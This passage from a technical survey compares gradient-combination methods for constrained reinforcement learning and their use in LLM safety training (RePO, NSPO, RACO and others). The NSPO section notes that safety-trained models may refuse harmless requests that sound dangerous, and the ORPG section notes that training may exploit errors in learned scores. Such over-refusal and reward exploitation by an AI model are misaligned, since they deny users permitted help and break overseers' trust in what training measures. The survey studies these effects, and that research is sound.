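The comparison with CPO is the most relevant to switching, because CPO reduces only cost whenever it can't meet the cost limit. SB-TRPO earned more reward on six of the seven tasks. It did so with almost no loss of safety on Car Circle and the swimming task, but it completed fewer episodes without a violation on Car Push and the two Goal tasks. The two methods were about equal on Hopper. Blending therefore seems to help an agent keep making progress on the task where CPO tends to stall, although some of the gain reflects a different trade-off between reward and safety.

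Wagner and colleagues could have isolated the effect of blending within their own code. Setting the safety bias β to 1 essentially turns SB-TRPO into CPO, but they tested only values from 0.6 to 0.9. Their main results also use advantages calculated from observed returns, and this choice considerably affects SB-TRPO's safety. A run with β = 1 and the same advantage estimates would therefore be a better baseline than the library version of CPO.

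A limit of zero is also a difficult setting for Lagrangian methods. Wagner and colleagues point out that the penalty weight can then only increase, so the result depends heavily on its initial value. They used the default settings of SafePO, the library that supplied the baselines, and did not tune the weight for each task. They also tried a limit of 15, which made the baselines less safe and raised their rewards only modestly on the harder tasks. This test is useful because 15 is close to SB-TRPO's own average cost of 18 on the two Goal tasks. A full comparison would vary the limit and the initial penalty weight as thoroughly as β.

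The experiment includes neither CRPO nor PCRPO. Wagner and colleagues say that no public code was available, although the PCRPO paper links to a public repository for its benchmark.

### An outside run of CRPO and ESPO

Fan and colleagues ran CRPO and ESPO as baselines for BSPG, which pushes the policy towards its cost limit from either side. They used one navigation task, SafetyPointGoal1, in which a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazards. BSPG earned the most reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the costs of CRPO and ESPO settled well below it. The paper reports the results as curves, and its experiments section doesn't give the cost limit, number of seeds or number of training steps. Fan and colleagues caution that one task doesn't establish a general ranking.

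The main measure is the distance between the policy's cost and the limit. This suits BSPG, which targets the limit directly, but a policy 5 over the limit scores the same as one 5 under. The reward comparison is also uneven, because BSPG used more of the cost budget than the other two methods.

CRPO's result is odd, since the method takes only reward steps while its estimated cost is within tolerance. If it settled well below the limit on this task, it was probably taking mostly reward steps, so cost steps are unlikely to have limited its performance. It may have learned more slowly than BSPG or reached a local optimum. Or the cost estimates may have varied so much between batches that they triggered frequent cost steps even though the average was low. An unconstrained run and a count of CRPO's reward and cost steps would help distinguish these explanations.

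If ESPO's band extended below the limit, it would have started reducing cost early, which would help explain why its cost was below the limit. The run gives little information about ESPO's efficiency, and its developers' count of updates on the humanoid task doesn't measure performance.

### CCPO and an outside run of PCRPO

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* first tests CCPO on emergency braking, a problem small enough to solve exactly. A car must stop before reaching a fixed obstacle, and the task cost penalises speed, braking effort and changes in acceleration. After 1,600 updates, CCPO stopped safely from all 15 initial states, and its task cost averaged 1.05% above the optimum. In a further evaluation, the average gap was 1.42% and the worst was 4.90%. CPO also stopped safely every time, but its average gap was 39.44%. PPO-Lagrangian, CUP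 and the penalty method P3O each violated the stopping condition from at least one initial state.

The true optimum is known here, so researchers can compare each method's reward with the maximum available. On most benchmarks they can only compare methods with each other. This problem is small, though, with just two state variables, distance and speed, and the test uses few starting states.

The second experiment covers four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with five seeds. It includes a run of PCRPO by a different research group. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, then the return, averaged over the last tenth of training:

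| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9% / 23.7 | 0.5% / 28.6 | 0.3% / 25.1 | 4.5% / 13.9 |
| PCRPO | 42.8% / 22.0 | 11.9% / 24.9 | 16.8% / 8.8 | 6.6% / 15.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.5% / 19.3 | 48.5% / 25.8 | 3.3% / 21.9 | 17.6% / 3.3 |
| CPO | 50.2% / 22.4 | 46.9% / 12.7 | 4.8% / 25.7 | 26.1% / 17.7 |
| FRI | 4.8% / 18.1 | 6.6% / 30.7 | 8.3% / 10.1 | 83.6% / 25.9 |

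PCRPO's results are mixed. On CarGoal it had about a quarter as many violations as PPO-Lagrangian with nearly the same return, and on RacecarGoal it did better on both measures. On DoggoGoal, which uses a four-legged robot, it did much worse on both. The difference in violations on PointGoal is smaller than its standard error. These results broadly support PCRPO as competitive, but they don't show the more uniform advantage that Gu and colleagues reported on their velocity tasks. The run didn't include CRPO, so it doesn't compare blending with switching.

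CCPO had higher returns and fewer violations than PCRPO on three tasks, and fewer violations but a lower return on the fourth. However, CCPO is designed to minimize the risk of any violation, whereas PCRPO allows violations as long as the average cost is within the limit. The CCPO paper doesn't state the limits or slack settings used for the baselines. If the limit was positive, a baseline could have violations in many episodes and still meet it. CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and PCRPO all had violation rates between 42% and 51% on PointGoal, which would be consistent with all three reaching the same cost limit.

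### Separating the causes

The effect of a band is easy to see in the two-parameter problem in which PCRPO got stuck above its limit of 1. Start each method at (2, 0.5) again and take very short steps. PCRPO and plain averaging both use a fixed band from 1 to 1.5:

| Method | Final cost | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| CRPO, tolerance 0 | 1.00 | −4.00 |
| CRPO, tolerance 0.44 | 1.44 | −3.24 |
| PCRPO | 1.44 | −3.24 |
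| Plain averaging inside the band | 1.50 | −3.15 |

PCRPO gets 0.76 more units of reward than CRPO with zero tolerance, but only because it exceeds the cost limit by 44%. CRPO gets the same reward when its tolerance allows the same cost. Plain averaging gets slightly more reward than PCRPO, again because it incurs more cost. It moves towards the point that maximises reward minus cost, which lies outside the band, so it ends up at the band's upper edge. In practice the bias can also be in the opposite direction, since a band below the limit lowers reward and makes a method look safer.

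When the gradients conflict strongly, projection also shortens the steps unless the algorithm rescales them. If both gradients have length 1, PCRPO's blended step is about 0.48 long when they are 150 degrees apart and 0.17 at 170 degrees, compared with 1 for a pure reward step. Shorter steps near the cost limit reduce the swings in cost, but switching with shorter steps would also reduce them.

For CCPO, the main question is how much of the gain comes from its learned risk signal, which may give useful information before the robot reaches a hazard. Feasible region iteration (FRI) learns from a simpler version of this signal, without CCPO's projection. It matched CCPO's low violation rate on PointGoal, which suggests that the signal can account for much of the safety gain on that task. But on RacecarGoal, 84% of FRI's episodes had a violation, so the signal is not sufficient everywhere. The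 comparison is loose because FRI also uses a different learning algorithm, one that reuses old experience.

Comparing four versions of one algorithm, each using either projection or plain averaging with either the risk signal or ordinary cost, would separate the effect of projection from that of the risk signal. The CCPO paper does not report this ablation.

Only one experiment described here, the comparison of PCRPO with SCRPO, keeps the band fixed and changes only the projection, and it is unclear which projection SCRPO used. So there is good evidence that some blended methods work well, but little that projection is the reason.

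### Designing a fair test

A fair test would run several versions of the same algorithm, with the same critics, network and advantage estimator:

| Version | Below the band | Inside the band | Above the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | g_r | g_r or g_c, depending on a threshold | g_c |
| Plain averaging | g_r | average of g_r and g_c | g_c |
| Projection | g_r | average of g_r⁺ and g_c⁺ under conflict, otherwise of g_r and g_c | g_c |
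| Tuned Lagrangian | g_r + λg_c | g_r + λg_c | g_r + λg_c |

Comparing projection with plain averaging measures the effect of projection, and comparing plain averaging with switching measures the effect of blending without projection. Other rules, such as BSPG's, could be added as further rows.

The versions should be compared at equal final cost. For CRPO, this means choosing the tolerance so that its average cost matches that of the blended methods. A more thorough comparison would run every version at several cost limits and plot reward against the cost actually reached. A method is better if its curve is higher, regardless of where its designers placed the band.

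Each update should change the policy by the same amount, measured by the trust region, whether it follows one gradient or both. Repeating the comparison at two or three update sizes is useful because switching should improve as updates get smaller. All versions also need the same number of environment steps. Matching the number of updates instead would be unfair if ESPO is included, because its updates use different amounts of data.

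The Lagrangian baseline needs as much tuning as the blended methods. Its main settings are the initial penalty weight and the rate at which it changes. PID-Lagrangian, which adds terms to the weight update to dampen oscillations, would be a stronger baseline than the standard version. A researcher who tries six band widths for PCRPO should also try six settings for the Lagrangian method, then use new seeds for the final results.

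The tasks should produce conflict between the gradients, because projection has no effect otherwise. A preliminary run that maximises reward alone shows whether the cost exceeds the limit. If it doesn't, the constraint is probably inactive and the task can't distinguish the methods well. It also helps to record how often the measured gradients conflict inside the band. At least one task should have a known optimum, as emergency braking does.

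### Measuring violations and noise

The final cost is a poor measure of safety during training. When the toy robot trained under CRPO, its cost after eight steps was 0.23, just within the limit of 0.25. Reporting only that cost would hide the fact that six of the eight policies exceeded the limit. The average excess, counting policies within the limit as zero, was 0.07, or 30% of the limit.

The results should therefore include both the share of policies over the limit and the average excess, counting any initial period of reward-only training. On a physical robot, violations during PCRPO's first 640,000 steps would matter as much as later ones.

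The main complaint about switching is oscillation, so researchers should measure oscillation within each run before averaging over seeds, for example by the standard deviation of the cost over the last 100 updates. Some of this variation comes from estimating cost with a limited number of episodes, so it helps to evaluate a sample of the saved policies on many new episodes.

Five seeds are often too few for the differences of interest. A common rule of thumb for the number of runs per method is

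16 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²

which gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. On the Hopper task, SB-TRPO's reward had a standard deviation of 377 around an average of 860. Detecting a difference of 20% would take about 77 seeds per method. For violation rates on PointGoal, where PCRPO's standard deviation was 4.5 percentage points, 13 seeds would be enough to detect a difference of 5 points. Four methods on three tasks with 15 seeds each come to 180 runs for a single cost limit, so it makes sense to choose tasks with less variable results.

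Finally, the test should use at least two batch sizes, because noise in the gradients makes projection behave more like plain averaging. Larger batches reduce this noise, so if projection is responsible for a gain, its advantage over plain averaging should generally grow with the batch size. If the advantage stays the same or shrinks, something else is probably responsible.

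## Applying projection and blending to the safety training of language models

Developers want a language model to answer its users' questions and decline harmful requests, but training for one goal can damage the other. A model trained hard on safety may refuse harmless questions or get worse at mathematics, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. Several groups have tried to reduce this tax with the gradient methods described above. The same geometry applies to language models, but some of the main difficulties are not geometric.

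### The constrained problem for a language model

The model is the policy, the prompt is the starting state, and each token (a word or part of a word) is an action. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, set out the usual constrained version, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023 as Safe RLHF. A reward model R(x, y) scores how helpful response y is to prompt x, and a cost model C(x, y) scores how harmful it is, with anything above zero counting as unsafe. Both models learn from human judgements. Training then solves

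maximise E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0

The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model π_ref, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without this penalty, training may lead the model to produce responses that score well only because the learned reward model overrates them.

The penalty also changes what the angle means. At an optimum with an active constraint, the KKT conditions become

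g_r − β g_KL + λ g_c = 0

where g_KL is the gradient of the KL term. The reward and cost gradients therefore don't have to be exactly opposed at the solution, unless g_r already includes the penalty. And if a method projects g_r and g_c first and adds the penalty afterwards, the final step may raise cost after all.

A cost limit of zero is less strict here than it was for robots, because a learned cost can be negative. A very safe answer might score −10. Negative costs make the average constraint easy to satisfy, but they also cause the problem that Peng and colleagues identified.

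### RePO and offsetting across prompts

Suppose a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though one answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. A robot's cost limit allows the same offsetting between episodes, but the robot's designers chose to permit some cost. With a language model, extreme caution in one answer does not make up for giving another user instructions for a weapon.

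Projection can't fix this, because it works with gradients that are already averaged over prompts. Suppose the cost-descent gradient is (4, 0) for the prompt with the safe answer and (−2, 2) for the prompt with the unsafe one. Their average is g_c = (1, 1). If g_r = (1, −2), the inner product of g_r and g_c is −1, so they conflict. Averaged symmetric projection then gives the step (1.35, −0.45). To first order, this step raises reward by 2.25 and lowers the average cost by 0.9 per unit of step size, as intended. But it lowers the cost of the safe answer by 5.4 and raises the cost of the unsafe one by 3.6.

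A different projection formula wouldn't help in general. A model with costs of −2.5 and −2.5 has the same average cost, and it could have the same g_r and g_c. Any rule that takes only these averages as input makes the same update to both models, even though only one is safe on every prompt. A joint method such as CoMOGA could treat each prompt as a separate constraint, but that would require thousands of gradients with billions of entries each.

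RePO (rectified policy optimisation), the method of Peng and colleagues, changes the cost before averaging. It replaces C with max(C, 0), so safe answers count as zero and can't offset unsafe ones. In the example the rectified average is 2.5, and it reaches zero only when both answers are safe. (Two unsafe prompts can still trade off against each other on the way there.)

The algorithm splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses. Safe responses contribute only a reward term to the update. Unsafe ones contribute

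(reward term − λ · cost term) / (1 + λ)

RePO raises λ in proportion to the average rectified cost, up to a preset maximum, and never lowers it. It blends reward and cost for unsafe responses and follows reward alone for safe ones, without measuring the angle between the gradients. One weakness is that the cost term uses an advantage, so it makes an unsafe response more likely if the response is less harmful than the critic expected.

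Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human judgements of helpfulness and safety. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF, which uses a Lagrangian penalty on the average cost, and SACPO, which trains for the two goals in sequence:

| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
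| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

Safe RLHF brought Alpaca's average cost far below the limit but still left 9% of responses unsafe. RePO reached a similar average cost and left 4% unsafe, as one would expect if rectification targets the right responses. In a separate test, Peng and colleagues started from a model that already met the average constraint but gave unsafe answers to nearly half the prompts. Training on the average constraint did not reduce the number of unsafe answers, but training with RePO did.

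The last two columns show that measured safety depends heavily on the judge. RePO's Alpaca model is 96% safe when scored by the cost model used to train it and 72% safe when scored by GPT-4, although the test prompts also differ. The baselines did not include a tuned weighted sum or Safe RLHF with a stricter limit. A stricter limit would be an informative comparison because lowering the average safety cost should also make some unsafe answers safe, while reducing helpfulness somewhat.

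Constraints on average cost remain common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, tests its algorithm on language models by limiting the expected harmfulness cost.

### NSPO and the null space of general abilities

RePO balances helpfulness and harmlessness, but safety training can also erode abilities such as mathematics and coding. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect these abilities without computing a gradient for them. Their method, NSPO, relies on the fact that a language model consists largely of linear layers, each of which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. It works as follows:

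1. Run the starting model on 1,000 sampled questions about common sense, mathematics and code, and record the input vectors that reach each layer. These are the columns of a matrix K.
2. Compute the square matrix KKᵀ and its eigenvectors.
3. Discard the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.0005, which are the directions that the sampled inputs use. The rest form the columns of a matrix Û.
4. At every training step, multiply the layer's safety gradient G by ÛÛᵀ before applying it.

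If the remaining eigenvalues were exactly zero, then ÛÛᵀK would be zero, and a step of size η would give

(W + η G ÛÛᵀ) K = WK

The layer's output would stay the same for every sampled input. The next layer would then receive unchanged inputs, so the same argument applies to each layer in turn, provided that training changes no other parameters.

PCGrad tests each pair of gradients and changes them only if they conflict, whereas NSPO blocks every change along the protected directions, including changes that would improve the model's general abilities. For example, in a layer with two inputs and one output, general questions might use only the first input. If the gradient for general ability is (2, 0) and the safety gradient is (3, 1), the two agree, so PCGrad would leave both unchanged. NSPO would still reduce the safety gradient to (0, 1).

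In return, NSPO protects general abilities more than a pairwise projection does. In a linear layer, the gradient of any loss on the sampled questions is a combination of the input vectors in K, so it has no component in the null space. The projected step is therefore perpendicular to the gradient for mathematics and to the gradient for code separately, whereas a step perpendicular only to their average could improve one and harm the other. NSPO avoids the offsetting that RePO addresses for general abilities, but its safety gradient is still an average over prompts.

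The protection is only approximate. With many more tokens than dimensions, KKᵀ may have no eigenvalues of exactly zero, so NSPO needs the cutoff. For an update Δ in the remaining directions, the squared change in output, summed over all sampled tokens, is at most 0.0005|Δ|². New questions have the same protection only if their inputs resemble the sampled ones. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps, and Adam's rescaling can push a projected step out of the null space.

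The cutoff works much like a trade-off weight. Lowering it shrank the null space, which preserved general abilities better but made the models less safe. Using more sampled questions had the same effect.

### What NSPO's results show

Niu and colleagues applied NSPO to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each relative to the group. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, using the safety classifier Llama Guard to compute the reward. The table gives some of the Qwen results. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores are percentages of harmful requests that succeed, so lower is better, while the mathematics scores are percentages of correct answers.

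| Method | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K (maths) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 74.8 |
| DPO-Mix | 18.7 | 41.5 | 81.4 | 74.4 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 57.9 | 37.2 |
| BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 |

W-DOOR, an earlier safety-training method, made the model about as safe as NSPO did but halved its MATH score. BFPO, which combines safety and helpfulness in a single training objective, preserved mathematical ability but improved safety much less. On Llama, NSPO reduced the HarmBench score from 7.5% to 0.2%, and the largest drop on a general benchmark was 2.9 points, for instruction following.

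None of the 14 benchmarks tests whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. A safety classifier is unlikely to penalise such refusals, and the null-space projection preserves only the behaviour that the sampled questions cover, so safety training probably still makes the model less helpful on these requests.

Niu and colleagues did not include a tuned weighted sum among their baselines. Their DPO-Mix baseline trains on an equal mix of helpfulness and safety preferences, and they did not vary the mix. DPO-Mix is also a weak baseline, since training with DPO on safety preferences alone left Qwen's HarmBench score at 18.3, worse than before training.

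The ablation compares NSPO with GRPO, run with and without a KL penalty. NSPO drops this penalty on the grounds that it pulls the model back towards a less safe starting point. GRPO without the penalty became safe but lost general ability, GRPO with it kept general ability but lost much of the safety, and NSPO did well on both. But the GRPO run with the penalty used the default weight, β = 0.1. A sweep over β would trace the trade-off between safety and general ability that the penalty can achieve, and NSPO's advantage would be more convincing if its result lay beyond that curve.

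NSPO adds little training time. On Llama, a training step took 85 seconds, compared with 81 for GRPO without the penalty and 108 with it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses orthogonal gradient projection to reduce the tax, treating safety training as a new task that should not overwrite earlier ones.

### One-sided projection in fine-tuning

When a customer fine-tunes a safe model on their own data, the model can become less safe even if the data are harmless. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks the cosine between safety and task gradients while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trains on harmful, mathematical and coding data, and reports periods when the two gradients conflict. It also finds that the safety gradient lies mostly in a few dominant directions. If so, a small batch of safety examples may be enough to estimate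 it, even in a model with billions of parameters.

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives safety priority. Writing g_r for the customer's task gradient and g_c for the safety gradient, it projects only g_r when they conflict, and then adds safety back with a weight ρ:

d = g_r⁺ + ρ g_c

This step always improves safety to first order, but it does not always improve performance on the customer's task. In the running example, with g_r = (2, 0) and g_c = (−1, 1), the total weight on safety is 1 + ρ, and task performance improves only if that weight is below 2. At ρ = 1 task performance stays the same, and at higher values it gets worse.

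*NeuronGuard* (2026) instead picks at random which of the two conflicting gradients to project and leaves the other unchanged. If the method then adds them, the running example gives a step of either (0, 2) or (2, 1), and (2, 1) makes the model less safe. Randomising treats the goals equally over many steps, but individual steps can still harm one of them.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give priority to reasoning. They train models that write out their reasoning before answering, and project the safety gradient whenever it opposes the reasoning gradient:

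d = g_c⁺ + β₁ g_r

To first order, the safety part of this update never harms reasoning. But the whole update can still make the model less safe, as it does in the running example, where β₁ = 1 again gives (2, 1). To keep projection from removing too much of the safety gradient, the method also favours reasoning examples that conflict with it least. As a side effect, the protected gradient leaves out the reasoning tasks that safety training is most likely to harm.

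On a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the projection step that preserves reasoning lowered the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 93.1% to 90.6%, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 33.7% to 32.5%. It also lowered a measure of safe reasoning from 78.0 to 68.7, which is surprising because projection can only shorten the safety gradient. The ablation has no error bars. It also compares the full method with only one version of the unprojected sum, so it doesn't show how well the sum would perform with a better weight.

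Sun and colleagues write that projection effectively eliminates the safety tax, but their results still show some loss of capability. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8% on LiveCodeBench before safety training and six points less afterwards. When they trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, its score for recognising risks in its reasoning rose from 38% to 73%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 86.6% to 85.3%.

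### RACO's update and guarantee

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward or cost models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each objective has its own preferences and so its own loss. Let g_r and g_c be the directions that lower the helpfulness and harmlessness losses fastest, and let w_r and w_c be the user's weights for the two objectives, which sum to 1.

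The method, RACO, modifies CAGrad in two places. It starts from the user's weighted sum, g_0 = w_r g_r + w_c g_c, instead of the plain average. It also clips the weights p_r and p_c that CAGrad calculates for its correction, so that p_r is at most w_r and p_c is at most w_c. It then rescales the correction to CAGrad's usual length, c|g_0|.

Chen and colleagues argue that without clipping, CAGrad can overcorrect towards the objective the user cares about less. In the running example with equal weights and c = 0.8, CAGrad sets p_r to 0.27 and p_c to 0.73, and helpfulness and harmlessness each gain 0.70. Clipping reduces p_c to 0.5, which changes the gains to 1.07 for helpfulness and 0.53 for harmlessness.

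But clipping has no effect in the most extreme case, where CAGrad puts all the weight on one objective. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and c is 0.4, CAGrad sets p_r to 0 and p_c to 1. Clipping shortens the correction from g_c to 0.2 g_c, but RACO then rescales it to its original length. The final step is (1.0, 0.6), which still makes the model slightly less harmless. The theorem that clipping speeds up progress doesn't cover this case because it requires both p_r and p_c to be positive.

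Chen and colleagues prove that CAGrad's convergence guarantee survives these changes, with the user's weighted loss in place of the average. Every limit point of training is a stationary point of that loss and is Pareto-stationary as well. After T steps, the smallest squared gradient of the weighted loss is at most

2 L_w(θ_0) / (η (1 − c²) T)

where L_w(θ_0) is the initial weighted loss and η the step size. Ordinary descent on the weighted sum is the case c = 0, and it has the same kind of limit point and a tighter bound. The theorem shows that RACO respects the user's weights, but any advantage over the weighted sum has to come from which stationary point it reaches, or how soon. RACO also has no cost limit, so a developer with a safety requirement would have to try several weights and check the results.

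### RACO against a swept weighted sum

Unlike the evaluations of RePO and NSPO, Chen and colleagues' evaluation of RACO includes a weighted sum with varied weights. They trained models with RACO, the plain weighted sum of DPO losses, and AMoPO, which also uses no reward model, at five weights from 0.2 to 0.8. For the safety experiments, they used preferences from BeaverTails and four models with about 4 billion parameters, two from the Qwen3 family and two from Gemma 3. They report a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness for RACO on all four models. When harmlessness had a high weight, models trained with RACO were slightly less harmless than the baselines but much more helpful.

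The results were more mixed when GPT-5.1 acted as a judge that puts harmlessness first. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won more than half of the comparisons against both baselines on every model. But across all weights, it won less than half in six of 24 match-ups, and its lowest win rate was 43%. The printed percentages are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests about 166 judgements per match-up. With that many judgements, win rates between roughly 42% and 58% would be compatible with no difference, and about half of the results fall in that range.

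Because of the sweep, this is the strongest comparison with scalarisation among these papers, though it isn't quite even. Chen and colleagues chose c separately for different groups of models, with values from 0.4 to 0.8. RACO's step can also be up to 1 + c times as long as the weighted sum's, so unless the optimiser rescales the steps, some of the gain may come from faster training.

Their summarisation data show how much averaging can hide. The two objectives there are quality and brevity, and in 60% of the 92,858 pairs the better summary is also the longer one, so the two losses pull in exactly opposite directions. Let a be the average quality gradient over the pairs on which the labels agree, and b the average over the pairs on which they disagree. At the start of training,

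g_quality = 0.4a + 0.6b

g_brevity = 0.4a − 0.6b

The averaged gradients conflict only if 0.6|b| exceeds 0.4|a|, so they can agree even when most pairs conflict. With equal weights, the plain sum is 0.8a, so the model learns only from the pairs that agree. If a and b are roughly perpendicular, the two gradients are equally long, and PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad all choose the same direction as the plain sum. The three methods can differ from the plain sum only when the weights or the lengths are unequal. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' report that RACO's advantage in a second summarisation task was largest at unequal weights.

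### Runs in which the gradients rarely conflicted

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, compared several combination rules within one training setup. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with separate learned scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each result is an average over three runs and three test sets:

| Rule | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
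|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| PCGrad | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| CAGrad | 5.18 | 6.63 |
| ORPG without projection | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

The plain-sum and PCGrad runs had no conflicts, so PCGrad never projected a gradient, and the small differences between the first two rows are noise. Most of ORPG's gain comes from its rule for non-conflicting gradients, which reduces the influence of the longer one. If one gradient is four times as long as the other and their cosine is 0.6, the rule changes the ratio of their contributions from 4 to about 3.5. The ORPG run had conflicts late in training, and projecting the conflicting gradients raised both scores slightly.

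A fixed weight of about 1.13 on the shorter gradient would have the same effect in that example. Fang and colleagues tested only reward weights of 1, so a tuned weighted sum might achieve much of the same gain. They also switched off the KL penalty and used the same learned scores for training and testing. Some of the improvement could therefore come from exploiting errors in those scores. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) also addresses unequal gradient lengths. According to Fang and colleagues, its method rescales the gradients and then looks for their minimum-norm combination.

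Conflict may be absent because most general instructions can have an answer that is both helpful and harmless. The two goals should conflict on harmful prompts, but GRPO may learn little from the hardest of them. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that the safety signal can vanish when all the sampled responses behave alike. Suppose the reward is a yes-or-no safety label and the algorithm samples four responses per prompt. If the model gives an unsafe answer 90% of the time, all four labels match in 66% of samples, and the prompt then adds nothing to g_c because every advantage is zero. At 99%, this happens in 96% of samples. The prompts on which the model is least safe then have the least influence on the safety gradient, and projecting that gradient can't restore their influence.
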